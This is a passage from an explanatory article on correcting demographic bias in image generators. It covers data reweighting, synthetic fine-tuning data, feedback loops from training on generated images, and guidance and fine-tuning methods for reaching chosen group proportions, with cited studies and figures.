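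The simplest remedy is to filter less. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images for DALL·E 3, partly because they had removed so many pictures of women. It also added narrower filters, for example for graphic sexualisation.

### Making some images count for more

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI had kept the filters and changed how much each remaining image counted. In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs but only 50% of the cats. Cats then make up two-thirds of the remaining images, and counting every dog image twice restores the balance. In practice, the training program multiplies each image's loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, by a weight.

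Nobody has to decide in advance which features to correct. OpenAI took equal samples from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which one an image came from. The weight is

weight = *P*(unfiltered | image) / *P*(filtered | image)

If the classifier puts the chance that an image came from the unfiltered set at 80%, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the pet example, dogs are half of the unfiltered set and a third of the filtered one, so a dog picture gets a weight of 1.5 and a cat picture gets 0.75.

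The classifier must not be too accurate. A perfect one would identify exactly which images the filter removes and give all the surviving images the same weight, so the reweighting would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model. It could detect that a broad category had become rarer without classifying any particular image with certainty.

When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, the model's output moved much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the problem. In the weighted captions, "woman" was only about 1% rarer and "man" about 1% more common than before filtering, as The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reported.

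The target distribution here was the unfiltered web data. A perfect correction would still have produced mostly male CEOs, and OpenAI said that fixing bias in the original data was a separate and harder task. But the same arithmetic works for other targets. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), the work OpenAI drew on, estimates the weights from a small reference dataset and needs no labels for sex or race. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) gives the version for diffusion models, the family that starts from noise:

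weight(*x*) = *p*_target(*x*) / *p*_biased(*x*)

Here *p*_biased(*x*) is how likely image *x* is in the data the developer has, and *p*_target(*x*) is how likely it would be in the data the developer wants. Multiplying the weight by *p*_biased gives *p*_target, so training on the weighted images is, on average, the same as training on the target data. If the reference set has equal numbers of men and women, the weights move the model towards generating men and women in equal shares.

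Reweighting can only change how much existing pictures count in training. Suppose 10,000 pictures of people in some job include 200 women. For women to make up half of the weighted total, each picture of a woman needs a weight of 25, and each picture of a man gets about 0.5. Half of the model's training on the job then comes from the same 200 pictures, and it may memorise them instead of learning how varied women in the job are. The shortage is often worse for race, as it was in the LAION data.

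A skew can also come indirectly from words that often appear together, as Girrbach and colleagues note. If captions containing "engineer" often also contain "hard hat", and hard hats mostly appear on men, then balancing men and women among the engineers leaves part of the skew in place. This may be why balancing works better for some skews than others. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) tested balanced data on CLIP models and found that fine-tuning was effective at correcting how often each group appeared, but less effective at correcting which groups were associated with which concepts. Balancing also tended to improve image classification but could hurt image retrieval. CLIP models are not image generators, although some generators use a CLIP text encoder.

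### Runway's synthetic images

If the missing pictures don't exist, a generator can make them. Runway, a company that builds image and video generators, tried this in 2023. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) called the method diversity fine-tuning in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, which takes far less computation than training it again from the start.

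The prompts started from a template with slots for the type of shot, age group, ethnicity, gender, profession, clothing and location. With 57 ethnicities, 170 professions, three options each for shot, age and gender, and two each for clothing and location, the template allows just over a million combinations. A language model, GPT-3.5, turned template sentences into more detailed descriptions with varied settings and camera positions, which produced about 89,000 prompts. Men and women were about equally common, but only 596 prompts asked for a non-binary person.

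Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) then made one image per prompt, and the team used the images to fine-tune both SDXL and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. SDXL could benefit from training on its own images because it could already draw many kinds of doctor from prompts that specified them. The aim was to get the same variety from the word "doctor" alone.

The team prepared two versions of the captions. One kept the words for ethnicity and gender, and the other left them out, so a picture of a female doctor might be captioned "a doctor at work". They then tested each model on 340 prompts that named no ethnicity or gender, generating ten images per prompt. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, labelled each person as male or female and their skin as light, medium or dark.

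Their measure was the disparate impact ratio:

disparate impact = *P*(*X*₁) / *P*(*X*₂)

*X*₂ is the group that the original model favours, and *X*₁ is the group compared with it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 31% women and 69% men, so its ratio was 31/69, or 0.45. A ratio below 0.8, which corresponds to about 44% women, counts as biased. The threshold comes from a rule of thumb in US employment law, which compares the rates at which employers select applicants from different groups. A generator has no applicants, so here the ratio compares raw shares, and the implied ideal is equal shares.

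| Model and captions | Light / medium / dark skin | Women | Ratio, women to men | Ratio, dark to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 81 / 2 / 18% | 31% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| with group words | 57 / 12 / 32% | 47% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| without group words | 61 / 21 / 18% | 61% | 1.57 | 0.29 |
| SDXL, original | 91 / 1 / 8% | 32% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| with group words | 85 / 2 / 14% | 31% | 0.45 | 0.16 |
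| without group words | 74 / 14 / 12% | 38% | 0.61 | 0.16 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved a lot when the captions included group words. Women rose to 47% of the people, which passes the threshold, and people with dark skin rose from 18% to 32%. SDXL barely changed in the same setting, and its share of women fell by a percentage point. It did better without group words, but women still made up only 38% of the people. Esposito and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two models.

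Percentage changes in the ratio can make these gains sound larger than they were. The ratio for dark skin in SDXL improved by 100%, from 0.08 to 0.16, while the dark-skinned share for prompts without group words rose from 8% to 12%.

### How the correction overshot

Without group words, Stable Diffusion 1.5 went from 19 points below an equal share of women to 11 points above it. The resulting ratio of women to men, 1.57, still passes because the rule only requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The inverse ratio, men to women, is 0.64, about as unbalanced as SDXL's 0.61, which fails. Esposito and colleagues recognised that the version with group words was more balanced, but they had to look at the shares to see it. A developer selecting for the highest ratio would have chosen the version that overshot an equal share.

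A two-sided rule would fix this. If the ratio had to fall between 0.8 and 1.25, women would have to make up about 44% to 56% of the people. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that many audits in the field measure the distance to an ideal without defining how large a deviation is acceptable in either direction.

The overshoot was larger when the training images were unbalanced. The Runway team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets of 11,900 images, each set showing people of a single skin tone, with captions that didn't name the group. After training on dark-skinned people alone, the model produced 81% dark-skinned people, 13% light and 6% medium. The original model had produced 81% light-skinned people. The new distribution was about as far from equal thirds as the original, with a total variation distance of about 0.48 compared with 0.47.

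Adding images of people with medium skin raised that group's share from 2% to 32% but cut the dark-skinned share from 18% to 1%. Adding images of one under-represented group can therefore reduce another's share, and a developer who tracked only the first group would miss this.

A balanced set of 35,600 images gave 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark skin, a distance of 0.07. The full set of 89,000 did much worse with the same kind of captions, giving 61% light skin. More images didn't help if the mix was unbalanced, and an even spread over 57 ethnicities doesn't guarantee an even spread of skin tones. SDXL shifted substantially only when balanced images were paired with captions that left out group words. That combination took it from 91% light to 48% light, 11% medium and 41% dark. With group words in the captions, it still produced 79% light skin.

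### How far to trust the labels

All of these skin-tone figures depend on BLIP-2's labels. When the team hand-labelled 750 random images, BLIP-2's labels matched theirs 99.9% of the time for gender but only 63.4% for skin tone. The team also used BLIP-2 to sort images into the single-tone training sets, so "dark-skinned images" means images that BLIP-2 labelled dark. One of the skin-tone options they gave the model was "black", explained as dark skin, which mixes a racial label with a shade.

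The same labeller graded the images before and after fine-tuning, and random mistakes alone would hardly turn 81% light into 81% dark, so that shift is surely real. But more than a third of the labels were wrong, so the gap between 26% medium and 34% dark could easily be due to labelling errors.

Labelling has improved since then. *BiasIG* (2026) compared several models' labels with those of ten trained annotators on 1,000 generated images. BLIP-2 matched the annotators on race 77.1% of the time, while a newer model fine-tuned on labelled faces reached 98.6%. These figures are for race and Runway's are for skin tone, so they are not directly comparable.

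Agreement that high may also be specific to generated faces, which often fit a category neatly. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the same 648 photographs from the web. Their agreement on race was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic classifier agreed with them almost as well, at 0.638, but even a better classifier can't remove disagreement among the people whose labels set its standard.

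Picture quality held up after fine-tuning. When people compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after fine-tuning without group words, they preferred the new faces 64.1% of the time and found the new images more photorealistic 55.1% of the time. An automatic score for how well images matched general captions hardly changed. Some of the gain probably came from learning from SDXL, a stronger generator. The fine-tuned models also inherited SDXL's faults, including a waxy finish in some pictures and a tendency to let one element of a prompt affect how another is drawn.

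### A mix without a rule

Runway's images teach a model that doctors vary, but not when that variety is accurate. The template varied the job, the person, the clothes and whether the scene was at home or at work, but it had no slot for a date or a named event. The images therefore include nothing to teach a model that draws a mixed group for "doctors" that "the doctors of a London hospital in 1840" should look different.

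The model wouldn't necessarily get the hospital wrong. It learned from a vast number of pictures before the fine-tuning, including historical ones, and a date in the prompt might be enough to make it draw on them. Or the fine-tuning might override the date, since it changed how the model responds to the word "doctor". Only testing would settle this, and none of Esposito and colleagues' 340 prompts was historical. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) provides a benchmark for how diversity interventions affect factual accuracy, which would be a natural starting point.

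A simpler check is to prompt a corrected model for "a male doctor" and see whether it still draws a man. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) warns that many correction methods overcorrect and then fail to produce the group that used to dominate, so it tests 34 occupations with both neutral prompts and prompts that name a group. Runway's evaluation used only neutral prompts, so a model that could no longer draw male doctors on request could have scored well.

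In principle, a model could learn the exceptions from its training data too. A developer could include pictures of dated or named scenes that show the people documented there, alongside varied pictures for open prompts. This would take historical research as well as computing power, and no template could cover every event.

### What later work improved

The closest successor to Runway's experiment is *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025). They worked with models that use a single language model both to interpret images and to produce them, piece by piece instead of by removing noise. For each neutral prompt, such as one for a nurse, they used FLUX.1-dev to generate six versions: a man, a woman, and a White, a Black, an Asian and an Indian person. They paired all six with the same neutral caption, reworded by GPT-4o.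 This balanced the groups within every prompt, whereas Runway had balanced its data only overall.

They also tested more thoroughly, with 160 images for each of 50 occupation prompts. Their bias score is the average gap between the shares of each pair of groups, which for two sexes runs from 0 to 1. The main model they corrected, VILA-U, began at 0.89, equivalent to a split of roughly 94% to 6%. Asking for diversity in the prompt lowered the score to 0.56, and fine-tuning on the synthetic images lowered it to 0.27. A further training stage, which penalised the model for favouring one group's image over another's, brought it to 0.25. Fine-tuning worked less well on a second model, TokenFlow, lowering the score from 0.84 to 0.55.

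Correcting the imbalance between the sexes in VILA-U's images did not make them more racially balanced. The race score, which is 0.5 when every image shows the same one of four racial groups, was 0.48 before the correction and about 0.5 after it. When Liu and colleagues targeted both attributes at once, fine-tuning reduced the race score to 0.32, but the sex score fell only to 0.46. A developer who balances one attribute therefore can't assume that others will become more balanced too, and balancing several together may weaken the correction for each.

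They also trained VILA-U to identify the sex and race of the people in the same images. This barely changed what it drew, and the sex score was still 0.83. Some models declined to guess the sex of someone in a given job but drew nearly everyone in that job as the same sex.

The experiment has some of the same gaps as Runway's. Like total variation distance, its score doesn't show the direction of an imbalance. The target was equal shares for every occupation, and the test included no historical prompts. An automatic rating of image quality also fell from 0.84 to 0.77 when the team corrected for sex.

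Other teams have paid more attention to what the added images look like. *SCoFT* (2024) uses a small collection of culturally representative pictures from five countries as good examples, and the model's own misrepresentations of those cultures as bad ones. Fifty-one participants from the five cultures compared the results and found that fine-tuning on the collection made the images less offensive and more culturally relevant. This method addresses how people are shown more than how often they appear, and the model may copy a small collection too closely.

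Balancing the number of images may not be enough. In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that struggle with objects in unusual surroundings. They added 229,000 synthetic images to even out the combinations of objects and surroundings. Images from ordinary text prompts didn't help, as accuracy on the worst-performing combination went from 35.0% to 33.5%, which is within the noise. When they kept the appearance of the original photographs and changed only the surroundings, it rose to 49.2%. Recognising objects is a different task from drawing people, but the result is a reason to check whether synthetic images resemble the data they are meant to balance.

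Later fine-tuning may also weaken a correction. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion for other purposes after direct edits to the model had reduced their gender skew. The correction weakened for all six professions tested, under all four fine-tuning methods. Corrections made through training data might weaken in the same way, though the experiment didn't cover them. This weakening matters most for open models, which users often fine-tune themselves.

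Changing the data is also possible only for some people. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) points out that methods of this kind need access to the training data or the model's parameters, and often costly fine-tuning, so outsiders can't easily apply them to a closed product. The company that owns the product can, but it may not want generated pictures in its data. Google removed AI-generated images from the training set for its Imagen 3 generator so that the model would not learn the artifacts and biases common in them, according to *Imagen 3* (2024).

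## What happens when generated images become training data

Some developers train on generated images, unlike Google with Imagen 3. Stability AI, as quoted by Taylor and colleagues, says it trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on data "including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Generated images can also enter training data by accident, when users post them online and data collectors scrape them along with photographs.

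Generated images can pass a skew from one model to the next. If a generator draws too few female engineers and people publish its pictures, the next model's training data will show fewer women among engineers than photographs alone would have. Deliberate corrections can spread too. If a developer balanced the pictures on purpose, someone who scrapes them later may mistake them for a record of who engineers are, unless they are still labeled as generated.

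### The loop in numbers

The following example is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a group appears in 30% of photographs. The first generator trains on photographs alone, and each later one trains on a set that is half photographs and half pictures from the generator before it. Each generator also exaggerates the skew in its data, multiplying the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by 1.2:

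training share = ½ × 30% + ½ × previous output share

log-odds(output) = 1.2 × log-odds(training share)

A 30% share means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.2 is the same as raising the odds to the power 1.2, which gives 0.36, or a share of 26.6%. The group therefore makes up 28.3% of the second training set and 24.7% of the second model's output. The first row of the table continues the sequence, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

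| Training sets after the first | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half generated, factor 1.2 | 26.6% | 24.7% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| All generated, factor 1.2 | 26.6% | 22.8% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Half generated, factor 2 | 15.5% | 8.0% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Half generated and set to equal shares, factor 1.2 | 26.6% | 38.1% | 38.1% | 38.1% |

In the first row, the decline stops at about 22% because the photographs keep pulling the share back up. Without photographs, the share keeps falling and reaches 0.5% by the tenth model. A factor of 2 matches the drop from 25% to 10% that Seshadri and colleagues measured for female engineers. With a factor of 1, the share would stay at 30%, apart from chance variation, however many generated pictures were used for training.

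In the last row, the developer sets the generated half to equal shares every time. The group then makes up 40% of the training set and 38.1% of the output, which is between the 30% in the photographs and an equal split. If the developer did this only for the second model, the group's share of the output would fall to 31.1% and 27.2% in the next two models. For the group to appear in half of the output, it would have to make up 70% of the generated half. Even keeping the true 30% would require 36% there, to cancel the exaggeration.

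The correction can also distort the reference figure. A collector who counts people in the mixed set finds 40%, and may mistake that for the real share. If the collector then adds an equal number of balanced pictures, the next set contains 45%, although the population hasn't changed.

How much a loop amplifies a skew therefore depends on the factor. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) reached a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis, finding that amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Image generators' outputs often don't behave this way in normal use, because high guidance favours whatever is already common.

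### Training on the previous model's pictures

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, with each generator after the first learning from pictures made by the one before. Classifiers labelled 1,000 outputs from each generator. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the share of the less common sex fell to 0% within ten generations. On FairFace, a dataset built to be balanced by race and gender, the groups stayed balanced.

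Image quality deteriorated severely in both chains. By the team's own test, the images had lost all value for training a classifier somewhere between the first and fifth generations. The 0% therefore comes from a generator that was failing overall, and is weak evidence about one that still produces convincing portraits. The main chains also used only generated data after the first model, which is the worst case. In a test on digits, with colours representing groups of people, keeping half of the training data real slowed the collapse considerably.

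Wyllie and colleagues then tried correcting the loop as it ran. For each training batch they drew a pool of candidates about 25% larger than the batch, and filled equal quotas for each group as far as the pool allowed. This preserved the balance between groups better than no correction, but on CelebA it still fell short of equal shares, partly because of the size of the pool. If a batch needs 100 pictures and the pool has 125, a group that makes up 10% of the pool can supply only about 12, however large its quota. On FairFace the generators made too few faces from the smallest combinations of race, age and gender for the quotas to work, even though the original data was fairly balanced. The correction may also harm the group it favours, because that group's pictures go through more rounds of copying and pick up more errors.

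The team also ran chains of classifiers, each trained on labels the previous one had assigned. On the coloured digits, accuracy dropped by 10–15% over 40 generations. But each classifier scored nearly 100% against its predecessor's labels, with almost no gap between groups, so an auditor who took those labels as the truth would have found nothing wrong.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) got much less alarming results from a single round in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then all of the images in two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and CC3M, with ones that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the original captions. They then trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and two captioning models on these sets.

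As the share of generated images in the training data rose, OpenCLIP's ability to find pictures of men and of women became more equal, while the gap between age groups widened and the gap between skin tones stayed the same. About half of the OpenCLIP results showed no clear trend. One captioning model got worse on a measure of how much more its captions reveal about a person's skin tone than human captions do. Its score rose from 1.1 to 3.1, while the other model scored 2.2 both with no generated images and with only generated images.

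Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The photographs were already about as skewed as the generated images that replaced them. The CC3M validation set had 3,166 images of people with lighter skin and 318 of people with darker skin. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which may have kept the models from learning anything about the people's age or sex. This second effect would disappear as generators improved, so it isn't reliable.

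A third possible explanation is the choice of prompts. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion hardly amplified a skew when they prompted it with captions from its training data, and Chen and colleagues also used captions written for photographs. The images Chen's team generated may therefore have copied the skew with an amplification factor close to 1. The short, open prompts that people usually type would probably give a higher factor. The two 2024 studies also measured different things. Wyllie's team counted who appeared in a generator's output after many rounds, while Chen's team never retrained an image generator. The mixed results from Chen's team therefore don't show that a generator retrained on generated images would avoid amplifying the skew.

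### Passing pictures through descriptions

A loop between models can change who appears in images, even if no model is retrained. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave photographs to LLaVA, a model that describes images, and asked for up to 60 words on the person's emotion or activity. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then drew a new picture from each description. In a smaller trial, the pictures changed little after the first pass, so the main experiment used only one pass.

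The people became younger, and in most categories more of them were women. In photographs of dancing and music, the share of women rose from 23% to 66% and the share of younger people from 33% to 86%. Among happy faces in RAF-DB, a dataset of close-up portraits, the share of women rose from 59% to 92%. In PHASE, a dataset of everyday scenes, the counts for happy people imply a smaller rise, from about 50% to 77%.

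Racial makeup changed less uniformly. Asian people made up 16% of the happy faces in RAF-DB before the pass and under 1% after it, while the Black share rose from 8% to 20%. Among surprised faces, the white share rose from 86% to 98%.

Most of this comes from the descriptions, which seldom mentioned age or ethnicity and usually called the subject "the person" or "they", so the generator had to supply those details. The drift therefore follows the generator's defaults, which don't always match the usual stereotype. The share of women in sports pictures, for example, rose from 9% to 20%, although models tend to associate sport with men. Another generator could drift in a different direction. In the audit by Wei and colleagues, over 60% of the faces that a model called SANA drew on a neutral prompt were very young white women, a different default from Hunyuan's mostly Asian faces.

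Some of the measured shift may come from a change of labeller, because Dogan and colleagues used the datasets' own labels for the photographs but LLaVA's for the generated pictures. That could hardly explain a move from 23% to 66%, but it makes the smaller changes doubtful.

Developers also use models to write captions for scraped images, as Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) note in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. If a caption leaves out that an engineer is a woman, a generator can still learn from the picture. But if someone makes a synthetic dataset from such captions alone, the new pictures will show whoever the generator draws by default.

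### When people choose which pictures to keep

Most people publish only the pictures they like, so the web holds a selected sample of what generators produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows mathematically that if each new model trains on the pictures users preferred, successive models move closer to those preferences and their output becomes less varied.

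Suppose half of a model's pictures show women, and users are 1.5 times as likely to keep any given picture of a woman. If they choose from many pictures and each new model trains only on their choices, women make up 60% of the first new training set, 69% of the second and 77% of the third. The exaggeration in the earlier example would not have changed an even split, but users' preferences do. A company that publishes balanced pictures could therefore end up with unbalanced training data.

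Models also learn from one another's pictures. Zhang and colleagues proved that two models training on a mixture of real data and each other's output settle at a stable point if the share of real data is large enough. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions about training that real generators don't meet, though experiments supported its main conclusions. They also found that selecting more of one model's outputs by user preference can eventually make that model match its own users' preferences less closely, because the selected outputs change the other model, whose outputs then help train the first. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the models instead of assuming they stay fixed. In that setting, users who keep seeing young faces might come to prefer them, and then choose more of them.

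Recent evidence suggests that such drift is easy to miss. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when language models were repeatedly trained on generated biographies, gaps between demographic groups grew early, while the standard measure of how well the models predict text was still improving. The effect was strongest when each model was trained on its own output. Nobody has shown the same sequence in image generators, but a team that checked only picture quality could miss such drift there too.

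Generated images can also serve as examples of what to avoid. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, trained a copy of a generator on the generator's own pictures, so that the copy had its faults in stronger form. They then steered the original away from the copy at every denoising step:

corrected estimate = original estimate + ω × (original estimate − copy's estimate)

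A larger ω makes the correction stronger. In a simple test with points on a plane, each new model trained on 1,000 real points and 1,000 generated by the previous model. With ordinary training, the later models ended up 6.7 times as far from the real data as the first, compared with 1.2 times with the correction. The method can also aim for a chosen target distribution, but it roughly doubles the computation per picture. These results show that generated data need not spoil later models, as long as the developer knows which data is generated and uses it differently from photographs.

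### Diverse faces from few people

A dataset can include each group in the right proportion and still contain very little information about the people it is supposed to represent. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) call this risk diversity-washing, where adding synthetic people only superficially answers the criticism that a dataset leaves groups out.

Their example comes from facial recognition, where one of them had built synthetic datasets to test how systems cope with poor-quality images. Commercial software from Synthesis AI let users control race, sex, age, hair and lighting. In a first trial with race set to random, it produced equal numbers of men and women. The people looked diverse at a glance, but most were white, and the software lacked variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

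A second case is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 computer-made faces. Microsoft built them from scans of 511 real people, only 30 of whom were Black men. Hispanic, Arab and Indian men were even fewer, as were Black, Hispanic, Arab and Indian women. If the software used every scan equally often, each would produce about 196 faces, so nearly 5,900 pictures of Black men would come from 30 individuals. Software can change their hair, clothes and expressions, but it can't add bone structures that nobody scanned. Whitney and Norman add that Microsoft published little about how it chose the hair and clothing, which can carry cultural meaning.

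Text-to-image generators pose a similar risk. Runway's prompts named many ethnicities, but every picture showed what SDXL had learned to draw for those words. The harm could be greater in test data than in training data, because a system that does well on a thousand variations of 30 faces may do badly on other faces, and the test would not reveal it.

### Data without anyone to ask

The second risk is that developers use synthetic data to avoid asking for consent. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that collect data deceptively, for example by breaking their own privacy policies, without having to prove intent. In settlements, it has made companies delete both the data and the models they trained on it, and losing a model can harm a technology company far more than a fine. Whitney and Norman list the photo company Everalbum and the weight-loss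 app Kurbo among the cases.

That remedy depends on tracing a model back to people who were misled. If a company trains one model on scraped photographs and a second on faces generated by the first, the link becomes hard to follow, and the company's records may not preserve it. The people in the photographs also lose what little say they had, because they don't know their pictures were used.

Whitney and Norman apply this to Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely criminals. Rite Aid had trained the system on images from its shop cameras without customers' consent. If it had used synthetic faces instead, they argue, the FTC would have had to rely entirely on its separate power over unfair practices. The FTC won the case on unfairness, so synthetic data wouldn't have stopped it from acting against the company. But the facts of the case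 were unusually bad, and with synthetic data the FTC would have lost the chance to step in before the system harmed anyone.

### The case for synthetic data

Collecting real pictures also has drawbacks, some of which affect the groups missing from a dataset. A company that wants more photographs of a small minority has to find its members, record them and store the results, which can expose them to surveillance. Hospitals and banks turned to synthetic records partly to avoid sharing real ones. Whitney and Norman accept these reasons for using synthetic data and think their own test of facial recognition needed it.

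Generated images can still compromise privacy, because generators can memorise training pictures and reproduce them. Developers can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model during training, but it usually lowers image quality. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) tested whether this loss is equal across groups. Under-represented groups sometimes, but not always, lost more quality than others, and a group's share of the data didn't fully explain the result. Developers therefore have to check image quality separately for each group.

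Synthetic data can also correct bias. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) argues that a publisher can constrain a generator to produce a fairer dataset than the biased one it learned from, so that other people can use the data without having to find and remove the bias themselves. It mainly addresses fairness in the decisions of models trained on the data, such as who gets a loan, and a constraint on those decisions doesn't guarantee realistic pictures of people.

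Synthetic images fill some gaps in training data better than others. A generator trained on many images of women and many of engineers can draw female engineers, even if few of those images show women as engineers. If the training data hardly includes a group at all, the generator has far less information about it, and more synthetic images only repeat its guesses. For such groups, Whitney and Norman propose that members create the synthetic data themselves, which would give them a say in how they appear and make consent easier to establish.

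## Steering the model towards a chosen distribution

A developer can steer a finished model towards chosen proportions of each group instead of changing the training data. Some methods push each image towards an attribute as the model generates it, and others train the model further until its output is close to the target distribution. Like synthetic images, both kinds of method do little for groups that the training data hardly includes.

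A single batch of images shows how the methods differ. Suppose a model generates images of eight men and two women for the prompt "a photo of a lawyer", and the developer wants five of each, which is three more women than the model produced.

### A coin toss for each image

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, add a term to the guidance formula. At each denoising step the program computes

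new estimate = usual guided estimate + γ

The term γ, called fair guidance, pushes the image towards one description, such as "female person", and away from another, such as "male person". Before generating each image, the program picks the direction at random from the target distribution. The two directions are equally likely when the target is equal shares, while a 70/30 target gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%.

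An editing technique called *SEGA* (2023) steers the model. As *The Stable Artist* (2022) explains, the program works out how the editing description would change the noise estimate and keeps only the parts where the change is large. It multiplies these changes by a chosen strength and waits a few steps before applying them. This preserves most of the picture's composition.

The coin toss ignores what the model would have drawn anyway. In the batch of eight male and two female lawyers, it pushes on average four of the men towards women and one of the women towards a man. That changes the sex of five people, when changing three men to women would have balanced the batch. If every push works, the batch has five women on average, but it has exactly five only about a quarter of the time.

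Friedrich and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with more than 150 occupations and 250 images of each. They counted an occupation as fair if 46% to 54% of its images showed women. The median occupation fell in that range both for jobs where the training data showed mostly men and for jobs where it showed mostly women, although some jobs stayed outside it. "Dishwasher" was hard to correct because the model often drew the machine. Instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results, and "homosexual" often produced only male couples.

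### Training on the shortfall

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, build the target into the model, so that it needs no steering later. During training the model generates a batch, and a classifier estimates how likely each face is to be male or female. The program then draws one label per image from the target distribution and hands the labels out so that the images have to change as little as possible:

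σ* = argmin Σ |*p*ᵢ − *u*_σ(i)|

Here *p*ᵢ holds the classifier's probabilities for image *i*, *u* is a label, and σ is a way of matching labels to images. Averaging over all possible draws gives the chance that each image receives each label. The distributional alignment loss uses only the images whose likeliest label is likely enough:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ [*c*ᵢ ≥ *C*] × CE(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of images, *y*ᵢ is the most likely label for image *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the probability of that label. The bracket equals 1 if *c*ᵢ is at least the threshold *C* and 0 otherwise. CE is the cross-entropy, which increases as the classifier's output *h*(*x*ᵢ) gets further from the label.

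In the lawyer example, the ten images are ranked from most to least male-looking. With equal shares as the target and the threshold of 0.8 that Shen's team used for sex, the first four images get the label "male" with a probability of at least 83%, and the last four get "female" with the same minimum probability. The fifth and sixth reach only 62%, so they are left out. The last four are the two women and the two least male-looking men, so the loss pushes the images of those two men towards looking female. If both images change, the batch has four women.

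Training can raise the share of women above 40%, even though a batch with four women triggers no correction. A model that draws women 40% of the time will produce three or fewer in 38% of its batches, and seven or more in only 5%. Corrections towards women therefore outnumber corrections towards men until the shares are even. Two further losses penalise unrealistic faces and unnecessary changes to the rest of the picture.

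### Balancing sex and race together

Shen's team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score, the same one Liu and colleagues used, has a maximum of 1 for the two sexes, 0.5 for the four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations of sex and race.

| Target of the training | Sex | Race | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
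| Equal sexes | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Equal racial groups | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Equal combinations | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Training for racial balance alone made the imbalance between the sexes worse. Even a model that balanced both could leave groups out. For example, a set of five White women and five Black men is balanced by sex and by race but has no White men or Black women. Setting a target for all eight combinations of sex and race fixed this and also gave the best scores for sex and race separately.

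Balancing the combinations of sex and race also cut the share of older people, roughly those over 40, from 20.2% to 14.7%, although age was not a target. Shen and colleagues then added a target of 25% older people and reached 24.8% on average, with more variation between individual jobs. They set the age target within each combination because otherwise the model might have met it by drawing young White women and old Black men.

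The correction was weaker on prompts unlike those used in training. On 40 prompts in more natural wording, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the score for sex fell from 0.60 to 0.32, but the score for race fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. When asked for a painting of a woman, the corrected model still drew women. More of them were Asian, but the number of Black or Indian women did not increase. In an informal check of a few celebrities, its picture of the rapper Snoop Dogg seemed less like him, which suggests that the correction could make descriptive images of real people less accurate.

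### Rewarding a varied batch

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Stable Diffusion 2 made 16 images per prompt, a classifier sorted them into four skin tones, and the whole batch received one reward:

reward = −√ Σ (shareₐ − ¼)²

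The sum runs over the four tones *a*. A batch with four images of each tone has a reward of 0, the highest possible, and a batch of sixteen images of the same tone has a reward of −0.87. Training makes the denoising steps that produced high-reward batches more likely and those that produced low-reward batches less likely.

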